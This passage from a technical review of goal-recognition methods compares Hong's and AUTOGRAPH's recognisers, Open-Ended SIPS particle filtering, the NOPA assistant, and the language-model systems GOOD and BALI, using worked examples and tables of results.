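| Find a lightly loaded machine and check whether a certain person is logged in to another | 1 | 2 |
| Compress all large files in a folder and its subfolders | 15 | 1 |

These figures make Hong's system look better than it would be at prediction. It can recognise a goal only once the actor has achieved at least part of it, which rules out most other candidates. Lesh and Etzioni's recogniser also keeps goals that the actor may achieve later, so it can be useful during the task. The figures also use different units, since Hong counts specific goals and Lesh and Etzioni count schemas.

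Hong's system took an average of 3.6 seconds per command on a 600 MHz computer, though task averages ranged from 0.01 to 25 seconds. Adding files and folders to one task raised the number of possible goals from about 10,000 to 100,000, and processing time grew roughly in proportion. According to Hong, who cites Lesh and Etzioni's *Scaling Up Goal Recognition* (1996), most earlier plan recognition systems dealt with fewer than 100 plans and goals. The 100,000 goals still came from the same 249 schemas, so the experiment shows that the system can handle many objects but not that it can handle arbitrary conjunctions.

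### One probability for each fact

AUTOGRAPH, the system in *Domain Independent Goal Recognition*, has no schemas and can treat any conjunction of facts as a hypothesis. Pattison and Long keep the space manageable by storing one probability per fact instead of one per conjunction, or 20 numbers instead of 1,048,575 for 20 facts. They assume that the facts are independent, so the probability that two facts both belong to the goal is the product of their separate probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for packages with unrelated destinations, but poor for a tower of blocks, where the position of one block limits the positions of the others.

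The recogniser works as follows:

1. It analyses the domain model and gives each fact a starting probability.
2. After each action, it estimates how many steps away each fact is. If a fact is closer than before, its probability rises, and if it is further away, its probability usually drops to zero. If the distance is unchanged, the probability stays the same, because the actor may already have achieved that fact.
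3. It divides the facts into groups whose members exclude each other, such as the possible locations of one package. From each group it takes the most probable fact, provided it is above a threshold. These facts together are the current hypothesis.
4. When it knows that the plan has ended, it considers only facts that are true in the final state.

The second step makes an exception for landmarks. When the actor approaches one, this step also raises the probability of the facts that lie beyond it. For example, if the actor must go south for a key before going north through a door, the recogniser should not rule out the goal behind the door.

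Pattison and Long tested AUTOGRAPH on five domains from planning competitions. *Precision* is the share of the hypothesis's facts that belong to the true goal, and *recall* is the share of the true goal's facts that the hypothesis contains. Three ways of estimating distance gave similar scores, and the table shows results for one of them.

| Domain | Precision halfway | Recall halfway | Precision at the end | Recall at the end |
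|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverlog (drivers, trucks and packages) | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Depots (trucks and stacked crates) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Zenotravel (air passengers) | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Storage (moving crates into depots) | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Halfway through the plan, AUTOGRAPH had found less than half of the goal's facts in every domain. These scores are hard to compare with those of recognisers that choose from a list, because a hypothesis with three correct facts out of four still gets most of the credit. The observations were also complete, whereas Ramírez and Geffner hid some actions. Pattison and Long gave the program as long as it needed and report no running times, so their claim that it scales well rests on the number of stored probabilities, which grows in proportion to the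 number of facts.

### Combinations of known goals

When the actor is pursuing several listed goals at once, the search can combine those goals instead of individual facts. With fifteen listed goals, limiting each combination to at most four reduces the number of combinations from 32,767 to 1,940.

Lesh and Etzioni suggest trying single goals first, then pairs if the observations rule out all single goals, and then triples. They think people rarely pursue more than three or four goals at a time, and such a limit keeps the procedure polynomial. In their experiment, however, the pairs were in the candidate set from the start. When students had to find a lightly loaded machine and also check whether someone was logged in elsewhere, the first command always revealed part of the goal. By the second or third command, only the correct pair was left.

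Moving from single goals to pairs works because the recogniser requires every action to contribute to the goal. An action that serves only the second goal therefore rules out the first as the only goal. Unfortunately, a pointless action has the same effect. In Lesh and Etzioni's example, someone returns to their home folder out of habit, and the recogniser could mistake this for a step towards a second goal. They hoped to learn a person's habits and filter them out. Lesh's *Adaptive Goal Recognition* (1997) later presented an algorithm that adapts a recogniser to one person's habits without labelled examples, and it improved performance in experiments in two domains.

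Tolerating irrelevant actions leads to the opposite mistake. If nine of twelve commands serve one goal and three serve another, the first goal alone passes Hong's two-thirds threshold. A recogniser that tried pairs of goals only when no individual goal passed would miss the second goal.

*A Model-Based approach for Recognizing Unknown Goal Combinations* (Yankovich and Kaminka, 2026) addresses the first of the two open problems that Kaminka identified. It is an extended abstract for a workshop, a format for early work, so it is better evidence of ongoing research on the problem than of a reliable solution.

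### Parts of goals and whole goals

Any plan that achieves two facts also achieves each of them separately. If a conjunction fits the observations, its parts will therefore often fit too, and the recogniser needs a reason to choose between the conjunction and its parts.

Suppose the grid model records the cells the actor has visited. The actor has errands at both C and A, and goes to C first and then towards A. The table compares two goals, "visit C" and "visit both C and A", using Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1 and equal priors.

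| Moves so far | Position | Visit C | Visit both C and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Three cells short of C | 64% | 36% |
| 9 | At C | 64% | 36% |
| 10 | One move beyond C | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | Two moves beyond C | 19% | 81% |
| 12 | Three moves beyond C | 9% | 91% |

The recogniser at first mistakes the subgoal for the whole goal, because an actor who wants only C has to go north, while one who wants both A and C could have started with A just as efficiently. The evidence favours the larger goal only once the actor moves on from C.

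A prior can stop the recogniser from adding a second errand too readily. If the observer thinks that only one in a hundred actors with an errand at C also has one at A, the larger goal does not become more probable than the smaller one until the sixth move beyond C. This delays recognition by five moves when the actor does have both errands.

The result also depends on whether the recogniser estimates the probability that the goal *includes* certain facts or that it *consists* of them. Suppose two packages independently have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of belonging to the goal. The goal includes both with probability 0.72, which is lower than 0.9, so choosing the set that the goal most probably includes would always favour a single fact. But the first package is the whole goal with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the pair is the more probable answer. AUTOGRAPH avoids this problem by choosing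 from each group of facts separately, although its results then depend on the threshold.

Hong uses rules instead of probabilities to choose between goals. If the actor has fully achieved two goals and one contains all the facts of the other, the recogniser drops the smaller one. If several goals remain, it keeps those that account for the most actions. When a user lists the files in a folder and then deletes one, the recogniser changes the inferred goal from finding a file to deleting it. These rules favour specific goals, so the recogniser can infer a goal that includes more than the actor wanted.

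### Side effects

After six moves north, the actor has also visited six new cells. Those cells can form 63 conjunctions, and the actor has achieved all of them. It took a shortest path to achieve the 32 that include its current cell, (0,6). More generally, Pattison and Long note that if an actor always plans optimally, every new state it reaches could be its goal.

Listing a folder's contents has similar side effects. The user who looked for "core" also saw three other files, so Hong's recogniser reported four goals, one for each file. Hong points out that a human observer could not have told these goals apart either, and that a general goal such as "find a file in this folder" would cover all four.

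An observer who knows that the actor has finished can rule out more goals. If the actor on the grid has stopped for good at C, the observer can rule out "visit both C and A", because the actor has not been to A. But the observer may not be able to tell a stop from a pause, and Lesh and Etzioni leave open how a recogniser could know when one task ends and another begins. *A New Heuristic-Based Model of Goal Recognition Without Libraries* (Pattison, 2015) presents a successor to AUTOGRAPH that also estimates how many steps remain in the plan.

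Knowing when the plan ends doesn't keep side effects out of the inferred goal. In Depots, trucks stop moving once they have delivered the last package. AUTOGRAPH then reports their final positions as part of the goal, which is one reason its precision there is only 0.52.

AUTOGRAPH bases each fact's prior probability on its role in the domain model. If actions can bring a fact about but no action requires it or undoes it, the fact gets a high probability, since it has no use except as a goal. Intermediate stages, such as a package being inside a truck, get a low one. Facts the actor could achieve in a single step get a probability near zero, because Pattison and Long reason that nobody would need a planner for them.

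In another test, AUTOGRAPH combined only the starting probabilities with the final state, leaving out what it had learned from the actions. Precision improved by about 41% in Depots and 50% in Storage, but fell by about 4% in Driverlog, where recall also fell by 16%. In Depots and Storage, the system had apparently been treating movement towards side effects as evidence that the actor wanted them.

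The starting probabilities are guesses about which goals people set in planning competitions. If a person only wants to go into the next room, the recogniser would almost never find that goal, because it takes one step and so starts with a probability close to zero. This has much the same effect as leaving the goal off the list.

### Goals the facts cannot express

In another of Hong's tasks, the user had to find a file with fewer than 20 words. The user ran a command that reported a file's word count and judged from that that the file was short enough. Hong's recogniser inferred the goal of finding the file index.tex with its word count and extension. Hong counts this as a success, because achieving that goal also means finding a file with fewer than 20 words. But an assistant looking for other suitable files would need to know about the 20-word limit, and none of the user's commands had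 made that fact true.

A larger search cannot find a goal that the model lacks the facts to express. If the actor wants to reach C before noon and the model has no clock, the closest goal the recogniser can infer is "reach C". The recogniser would make the same prediction for an actor with no deadline, so it could not explain why this actor turns back at noon.

A fuller goal space can also make such cases harder to notice. The rationality measure for six moves north was 0.60 when only A and B were on the list, but it is 1 when every cell is a candidate, because the moves fit (0,6) perfectly. If the actor is really walking north to stay out of a camera's view, the measure gives the observer no warning that the true goal is missing.

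## Proposing and filtering goals while the agent acts

When there are too many possible goals to score, an observer can consider a few guesses at a time and replace the poor ones as the agent acts. People seem to do something like this. If a friend walks to the kitchen, you might guess that they want tea or a snack, and lean towards the snack once they open the fridge. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an algorithm called Open-Ended SIPS and compares its guesses with people's.

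### Particles, proposals and weights

Open-Ended SIPS is a *sequential Monte Carlo* method, also called a particle filter. Each *particle* consists of a guess about the actor's goal, a predicted plan and a weight. The weights, scaled to sum to one, estimate the goals' probabilities. The observer chooses the number of particles, N, which can be far smaller than the number of possible goals.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), an earlier algorithm introduced by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, also used particles but needed a list of goals. It assumes that the actor plans only a little way ahead, so the recogniser extends a predicted plan only when the actor reaches the end of it or departs from it. This saves computation and allows for actors who fail through poor planning, for example by using up a key too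 early. SIPS can bring back a goal that it dropped earlier, but only from the original list, which had between three and twenty goals in the experiments. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues describe this as a limitation, since people can pursue infinitely many goals.

Open-Ended SIPS instead generates goals as it runs, using a *proposal distribution* q(g) to guess them quickly from what the actor has just done. This assumes that an observer familiar with a setting knows which subgoals tend to go together. For example, someone who has boiled a kettle may next add tea to the water, and someone who has stacked N on G in a word game may be spelling SONG.

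Quick guesses are biased towards whatever comes to mind easily, so the algorithm gives each new particle an *importance weight* that corrects for this:

w(g) = P(g) · P(a₁, …, a_t | g) / q(g)

Here P(g) is the goal's prior probability and P(a₁, …, a_t | g) is the probability that an actor with that goal would have taken all the actions so far. Suppose PINK and SINK each have a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 0.2, but the proposal distribution produces PINK 40% of the time and SINK 10% of the time. PINK will turn up four times as often as SINK, but each PINK particle gets a quarter of the weight (0.005 rather than 0.02), so over many draws the two words receive the same total weight.

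### Open-Ended SIPS step by step

After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws N new goals from the proposal distribution.
2. It simulates how an actor with each new goal would have planned from the beginning, and gives the goal an importance weight.
3. It updates the plans of the existing particles and multiplies their weights by the probability of the latest action.
4. It draws N particles from the combined collection, with chances proportional to their weights. This is called *resampling*, and it tends to remove goals that fit badly.
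5. It merges particles with the same goal by adding their weights.

The probability of an action depends on how efficient that action is for the goal. If C(s, a) is the estimated cost of the cheapest plan that starts in state s with action a, then

P(a | s, g) = e^(−βC(s, a)) / Σ e^(−βC(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions available in that state. Like Ramírez and Geffner's formula, this makes wasteful behaviour exponentially less likely, but it scores each move separately.

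Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an actor who stacks I on N, which sits on K. The tower spells INK from top to bottom, so the proposal distribution suggests PINK. Then the actor stacks T on P. An actor spelling PINK would not have covered the P, which it needed next, even though INK still matches the end of the word.

A simplified example shows the effect on the weights. Suppose the recogniser has three equally weighted particles, PINK, SINK and WINK, and the actor is holding T. The actor can put T either on the table or on P, and the letters S and W are uncovered nearby. For SINK and WINK, both choices leave the same amount of work, so each has a probability of 50%. For PINK, the whole plan takes three moves if T goes on the table but five if it goes on P, because the actor will have to move T again. With β = 1, the probability of stacking T on P is then only 12%.

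When the actor does stack T on P, PINK's weight therefore falls from 33% to 11%, and the other two rise to 45% each. If the recogniser then draws three particles independently, PINK has a 71% chance of disappearing. It can return if it is sampled again from the proposal distribution, but its new weight must still reflect the move that counted against it.

Checking late guesses against the whole history makes the total running time grow, in principle, with the square of the number of actions, though the algorithm can reuse earlier calculations and in practice the growth is closer to linear. The check also partly addresses the worry that goals are invented to fit past behaviour. Each word's prior depends on how common the word is, so a word gains no advantage from being proposed after the actor has built most of it.

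### The Block Words experiment

Ramírez and Geffner's block-stacking problems gave the recogniser a list of twenty words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues told 100 people only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters that the actor could spell with the available blocks. Participants watched animations and, at several pauses, could type new guesses and remove old ones. Each correct answer earned a bonus of ten cents divided by the number of guesses, which discouraged long lists. Each participant saw eight of the sixteen scenarios, so 50 people completed each one.

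The scenarios fell into four conditions:

- *Bottom-up friendly:* the actor stacks the word more or less in order, so completing the latest tower is usually enough.
- *Irrational alternatives:* some natural completions make no sense given the actor's other moves, as with PINK.
- *Garden paths:* the first few moves suggest one word but turn out to be preparation for another.
- *Uncommon words:* the goal is a word people might not think of, such as AFT, CHUMP, WIZARD or BANISH.

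The researchers compared people's guesses with those of three recognisers: Open-Ended SIPS, exact Bayesian inference, and the proposal distribution alone. Exact inference scored every dictionary word that the blocks could spell, between 145 and 807 words depending on the scenario. The proposal distribution alone did not check whether the actor's moves made sense for each word.

The proposals came from a letter-level *n-gram model*, which predicts a letter from the few letters next to it. The model first tries to complete the tower the actor has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the model checks whether the actor was uncovering a block to use elsewhere. If that fails too, it completes a random tower, favouring those that look most like parts of words.

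The measure of similarity was *intersection over union*, which adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If people are split evenly between TAKE and MAKE, and a recogniser is split evenly between TAKE and FAKE, the score is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The results were:

| Compared with people's guesses | Intersection over union |
|---|---|
| Open-Ended SIPS | 0.33–0.36 |
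| Exact inference | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Another group of participants | 0.44 |

The overall differences between the recognisers are small. Two choices may also have favoured Open-Ended SIPS. The researchers tuned its settings, including the number of particles, to match the same human guesses. They also excluded 139 of the 800 scenario responses because the participant added guesses but never removed any, which they took as a failure to follow instructions. Some of these people may have guessed without filtering, and leaving out their responses would make people as a whole look more like a filtering algorithm.

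The individual scenarios are more persuasive. In one, the actor stacked M on F. People and both planning-based recognisers favoured TAKE over MAKE and FAKE, because the move covered the F needed for FAKE and used the M needed for MAKE. Proposals alone did not produce this preference. Across the irrational-alternatives condition, people and Open-Ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than proposals alone, so people evidently consider whether the actor's moves make sense.

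People also made mistakes that exact inference avoids. In one garden-path scenario, the early moves suggested ATOM and CUSTOM, and both people and Open-Ended SIPS with two particles still gave these words a lot of weight after eight actions. Proposals alone did not get stuck, because they depend on the latest move and not on earlier guesses. With more particles, Open-Ended SIPS mostly recovered from this mistake, while people persisted in it longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may think of new possibilities only at certain moments rather than after every move.

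### Accuracy and running time

An observer who wants to find the goal rather than imitate people can compare the methods by the average probability each gave the true word. The table shows results with two methods of simulating the actor's plans, one of which needs more computation than the other. The standard deviation shows how much the probability varied between runs of the same method.

| Method | Particles | Seconds per action | Probability of the true word | Standard deviation |
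|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, cheaper planning | all words | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Exact inference, costlier planning | all words | 37.95 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Open-Ended SIPS, cheaper planning | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-Ended SIPS, cheaper planning | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Open-Ended SIPS, costlier planning | 20 | 2.14 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| Proposals alone | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.145 | 0.171 |
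| Proposals alone | 50 | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

With two particles and less computation for planning, Open-Ended SIPS was about 90 times faster than exact inference and slightly more accurate. The probabilities are low for every method, presumably because the average includes early moments when many words were still possible.

Surprisingly, the approximation beat the exact calculation, which used the same prior and the same assumptions about the actor. This is probably because the proposal distribution favours words the actor has visibly begun, and this bias helped more often than it hurt in these sixteen scenarios. It might not help with an actor who prepares its blocks in a less revealing order. Zhi Xuan's *Research Statement* (2024) claims only that the algorithm matches exact inference over as many as 800 goals.

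Adding particles hardly changed the average accuracy but made individual runs much more reliable. With only two particles, one run may put most of its weight on the true word while another never proposes it. An assistant that watches a person once gets only one run, so using more particles would often be worth the extra second.

### Goals that are never proposed

The recogniser in this experiment had no short list of goals, but it still drew on a dictionary and assumed that the actor was spelling a word. If the actor had been sorting the blocks by colour, no particle could have represented that goal. A typology in the proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) separates goal inference within a known hypothesis space from inference that goes beyond it. Open-Ended SIPS belongs to the first category, even though it never visits most of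 the space.

A goal outside the dictionary has a prior of zero, so it gets no weight even if the letter model produces it. Suppose the dictionary leaves out names and the actor is spelling TINA. If R and E are also among the blocks, every move fits RETINA, and the recogniser may give that word a high probability. The only sign of the mistake is that the actor stops without adding R and E.

Some omissions would be easier to notice. If CHUMP were missing from the dictionary, HUMP would look right until the actor put C on top of it, and then no word would fit. As with a fixed list, the observer would see this only in the weights before scaling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not remove any true word from the dictionary, so their experiment does not measure how the recogniser behaves in either case. Deleting CHUMP and rerunning that scenario would be a simple test.

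A goal in the dictionary can also receive no weight because the proposal distribution never produces it. This can delay recognition, as with the word CHUMP. The actor's moves made JUMP and HUMP seem likely, and most people thought of CHUMP only at the twelfth and last action. Open-Ended SIPS with two particles recognized it similarly late. Exact inference considered every word throughout and gave CHUMP a substantial probability by the tenth action, despite its low prior.

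If the proposal distribution produces the true goal with probability q on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once in T steps with N draws each is

1 − (1 − q)^(NT)

For twelve actions, with q the same throughout, this gives:

| Chance of the true goal on each draw | 2 draws per action | 10 draws per action | 50 draws per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
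| 1% | 21% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures overstate how soon the observer will find the goal. The goal may first appear at the end, and resampling may remove it soon after it appears.

More particles help only if q, the chance that a draw proposes the true goal, is above zero. The observer could guarantee this by reserving a tenth of the draws for words picked at random from the whole dictionary. With 800 words, each word would then have at least a 1 in 8,000 chance per draw. But with 50 draws after each of twelve actions, a word that the proposer otherwise never suggests would still come up only about 7% of the time. Raising that chance to 50% would take about 460 draws per action, and the observer might as well score all 800 words instead.

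Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off when they compared proposal methods. With two particles, a broad method that completed any tower on the table gave the true word an average probability of 0.115, while a narrow one that concentrated on the tower the actor had just added to gave it 0.163. The broad method needed five particles to reach about the same level, at 0.162, and adding more did not improve it further. With 50 particles, it was still slightly behind the narrow method, at 0.160 against 0.176. Filtering made up for many of the bad guesses, since without it the broad method stayed at about 0.07 however many guesses it made.

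The narrow method did better because these actors mostly worked on the tower relevant to their goal. It would fail to propose the true goal of an actor who mostly worked elsewhere. Proposing goals based on subgoals that usually occur together has a similar weakness, since this rarely produces unfamiliar combinations of familiar subgoals.

### Proposing new goals only when the old ones fail

An observer can avoid some of this work by looking for new goals only when the current ones no longer fit the agent's actions. The household assistant NOPA (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) does this. It watches a person in a simulated apartment, infers their goal, and helps. A goal is a set of relations between objects with a count for each, such as two plates on the dining table.

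In NOPA, a neural network compares the apartment's current state with its initial state and proposes K goals, called particles. A planner predicts the person's next few actions for each goal. If the person does something that is not in a particle's predicted plan, NOPA discards that particle. It draws K new goals when no particles are left or when the predicted plans run out. Having no particles left in effect means that no current guess fits, but NOPA responds by searching again and does not report that the person's goal may be unlisted.

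This rule is cruder than weighting because a single unexpected step can eliminate a correct goal, whereas Open-Ended SIPS would only make that goal less likely. NOPA partly compensates by allowing several particles to have the same goal but different plans, so the goal remains if the person follows any of those plans.

The assistant can help before it knows the whole goal. For each relation it might bring about, it counts how many particles include that relation, and it prefers relations that are likely to be needed and that it can achieve faster than the person. Suppose the person has picked up two forks, and the particles all include two place settings but differ on which table to use. The assistant then hands the person two plates instead of guessing a table and putting them there. This resembles Lesh and Etzioni's search for a part that all the remaining goals share.

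Puig and colleagues report that NOPA outperformed all the assistants they compared it with. They trained the proposal network on up to 6,000 simulated episodes from five kinds of task: setting the table, loading the dishwasher, stocking the fridge, preparing a meal and getting snacks. The relations could describe many other arrangements of the same objects, such as hiding the forks in the fridge, but a network trained on these tasks would be unlikely to propose them. If the network kept proposing familiar kinds of goals, NOPA would discard them and draw more like them.

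Work on more general ways to propose goals is still at an early stage. Zhi Xuan's 2025 grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, lists a paper on open-ended goal inference across many domains as a first-year milestone. *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, moves from words to cooking and reports that people's predictions correlated with those of its Bayesian models.

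Goals are unusually easy to propose in Block Words because a dictionary with word frequencies shows which letters go together. No such dictionary exists for everything a person might do in a kitchen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two substitutes. The domain model may reveal which subgoals are useful for which goals, and large language models may already contain much of the knowledge about which subgoals people combine.

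## Using language models to generate candidate goals

Large language models are trained on text that describes many things people do and want, so they can suggest goals that no designer listed. If someone puts a pan of water on to boil, for example, a language model can suggest pasta, tea or a boiled egg. It can also describe a goal that a domain model has no facts for, such as staying out of a camera's view. But a planner cannot score a goal stated only in words, so the language model often has to score the goals as well as propose them.

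A model can fail at either proposing goals or scoring them, even if it does the other well. It might never propose the boiled egg, in which case scoring can't select it, or it might propose the boiled egg but rank tea first whatever the person does next.

### Inferring goals from a conversation

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use language models for both jobs. Their system, GOOD, helps with shopping or housework and learns what a person wants by talking to them. Its list of goals starts with a single entry, the "Unspecified Goal". After each reply from the person, GOOD does the following:

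1. For each goal on the list, it prompts a language model to play a person who wants that goal, and calculates how likely the model would be to produce the person's actual reply.
2. It does the same for the Unspecified Goal, using a prompt that describes a person but gives no goal.
3. If the Unspecified Goal makes the reply most likely, GOOD prompts a language model for new goals.
4. It removes goals that a language model judges irrelevant or unsafe, and goals that have been the least likely for several rounds.
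5. It scores the revised list and acts on the most likely goals.

Suppose the list contains cocoa and noodles, and the person asks for something refreshing. Someone with no particular goal is more likely to make this request than someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so GOOD looks for new goals.

The Unspecified Goal is a catch-all hypothesis with a usable likelihood. On the grid, the random-walk catch-all and the listed goals had likelihoods on different scales. GOOD avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that one model assigns to the same words.

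To test the scoring, Ma and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with five answers, reworded each answer in four ways and treated the 20 rewordings as goals. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ranked a rewording of the right answer first 94.4% of the time, or 93.2% with the Unspecified Goal on the list. A 70-billion-parameter version scored 88.3% and 86.4%. Adding the Unspecified Goal therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but the right answer was always on the list, so the test does not measure how often the Unspecified Goal ranks first when the right answer is missing.

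Human raters scored GOOD significantly higher on shopping and household tasks than a version that just asked a language model for the most likely goal. GOOD's scores did not differ significantly from those of a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the whole conversation.

In a later version of GOOD, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replace the role-play with comparisons. A language model looks at two candidates at a time and judges which is more likely given the conversation. A clear winner gets two winning points and the loser gets two losing points. If the two seem equally likely, both count as winners, and if they seem equally unlikely, both count as losers. A candidate's score is

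α / (α + β)

where α is its winning points plus one and β is its losing points plus one. By default, GOOD acts on a candidate if the score is at least 0.85 and the variance of the estimate is at most 0.02. Three clear wins without a loss are enough, since α = 7 and β = 1 give a score of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. Those wins could all be over poor candidates, although counting equally unlikely pairs as losses gives some protection.

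A test of this version on 30 multiple-choice questions separated proposing candidates from scoring them. In one condition, the candidate list contained rewordings of all five answers. In the other, a language model generated ten candidates from the question alone.

| Method | Right answer on the list | List generated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Prompting for the likeliest candidate | 59–63% | 32–34% |
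| Prompting for a probability for each candidate | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answering the question directly, without a list | – | 37% |

The scoring method mattered a lot when the right answer was on the list, but hardly at all when a model had to generate the candidates. If comparing pairs works as well on generated lists as on supplied ones, the generated lists included the right answer only about a third of the time. The test is small and its questions are not about anyone's goals, so the exact figures may not apply to a shopping assistant. The results still suggest that better scoring alone will not solve open-set recognition.

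### Combining words with actions

GOOD infers goals from what people say, while Open-Ended SIPS, the particle filter that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed, infers them from what people do. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use both. Their system, BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), controls a robot that takes turns with a person to cook a meal. The person starts with a vague request, such as a quick Italian dinner, and then begins to cook. BALI works as follows:

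1. **Interaction summary.** BALI condenses the person's requests and actions into one sentence that gives the likely dish, the stage of cooking, the items in use and sensible next steps. This keeps the robot from overreacting to a single ambiguous action.
2. **Goal list.** A language model uses the summary, the requests, the action history and the available ingredients to suggest dishes. It scores each dish by how well it fits. After each new action, BALI drops dishes that no longer have support and adds new ones.
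3. **Question.** If the robot is uncertain enough, it asks the person something and adds the answer to the evidence.
4. **Planning.** BALI builds a tree of possible future actions, alternating between the robot and the person. A language model removes actions that do not suit the current goals. The robot takes the first step of the best sequence and then plans again.

The planner gives each action a the score

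S(a) = Σ w_g F_g(a) + Σ w_l F_l(a)

where F_g(a) is how strongly goal g calls for the action, F_l(a) is how strongly request l does, and the w's are adjustable weights. The first sum runs over the goals on the list and the second over the person's requests. When the robot has no list of recipes, a language model supplies the F values. The best sequence is the one with the highest total.

For example, suppose the robot is considering fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, the person has asked for something healthy, and all the weights are 1. Cutting fruit might score 0.9 for each dish and 0.6 for the request, for a total of 2.4. Boiling water might score 0.8 for oatmeal, 0.1 for the parfait and 0.3 for the request, for a total of 1.2. The robot would cut the fruit, which is useful for either dish.

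### When to ask a question

A question can settle what the robot would otherwise have to guess, but frequent questions are annoying. BALI therefore uses an interruption cost C(t) that is highest just after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum. It measures uncertainty by the *entropy* of the probabilities over the listed goals:

H(g) = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Entropy is zero when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n goals are equally likely. The robot asks a question if

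H(g) > C(t) · log n.

With four equally likely goals, the entropy is log 4, which is 2 bits if the logarithm has base 2. The right-hand side is then 2C(t), so the robot asks as soon as C(t) falls below 1. The table shows the rule for four goals with an invented cost that falls from 1.2 to 0.4 over four steps.

| Steps since the last question | C(t) | Entropy needed to ask | Four goals at 25% (2 bits) | One at 70%, three at 10% (1.36 bits) | One at 90%, three at 3.3% (0.63 bits) |
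|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Ask | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Ask | Ask | Wait |
| 4 or more | 0.4 | 0.8 | Ask | Ask | Wait |

Ghose and colleagues multiply the cost C(t) by log n because they think resolving uncertainty is worth more when there are more goals. But dividing both sides of the rule by log n shows that it compares C(t) with the entropy as a share of its maximum. A robot considering twenty equally likely goals is therefore no quicker to ask than one considering two.

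The rule also measures uncertainty only among the listed goals. If all four dishes are wrong but one has a probability of 90%, the robot will never ask.

BALI chooses a question by estimating how much each one would reduce the entropy. Suppose two of four equally likely dishes are warm and two are chilled. Asking "warm or chilled?" leaves two dishes whatever the answer, which reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1. If only one of the four dishes needs a blender, asking about the blender identifies the dish a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three, which reduces the entropy by 0.81 bits on average.

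BALI would get this comparison wrong because, for simplicity, it assumes that all answers are equally likely. The blender question would seem to remove 1.21 bits and look better than the temperature question. Calculating the probability of each answer from the goal probabilities would fix this.

### BALI's results with and without a list of recipes

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI with a simulated person who made one of 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies or parfaits. The robot had no list of recipes in the open condition and all 30 in the closed condition. Each of the 967 runs started with a different pair of food preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". A recipe took 22.7 steps on average.

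The comparison systems were GOOD, a language model that chose actions from the stated preferences alone, and a planner that used only the person's actions. The small language model was Phi-4-mini and the larger one was Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Top-1* accuracy is the share of time steps at which the robot's first guess was the right dish, and *top-3* accuracy is the share at which the right dish was among its first three guesses. Mistakes are counted as the number of unnecessary steps per run.

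| Method | Top-1, open | Top-3, open | Mistakes, open | Top-1, closed | Top-3, closed | Mistakes, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 | 53.5% | 83.9% | 6.2 |
| Larger language model | 45.4% | 74.9% | 11.4 | 51.2% | 83.1% | 6.2 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 | – | – | 2.1 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 | 49.1% | 82.1% | 5.0 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 | 62.5% | 88.9% | 1.9 |
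| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 | 64.0% | 90.3% | 1.6 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| BALI with stored plans | – | – | – | 68.4% | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| BALI with stored plans and questions | – | – | – | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0 |

In the open condition without questions, BALI's first guess was right only slightly more often than GOOD's, but the robot made less than half as many mistakes with BALI. Letting BALI ask questions, about two per run on average, raised the share of correct first guesses by almost 18 percentage points.

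BALI with questions, GOOD and the small language model were all more accurate without the list of recipes than with it. This is surprising, because knowing the possible answers should make the task easier. The team may have marked guesses more generously in the open condition. A guess of "pasta with tomato sauce" might count as right for several recipes, whereas in the closed condition the robot had to pick the exact one. The team does not explain in the body of the paper how it matched free-text guesses to recipes.

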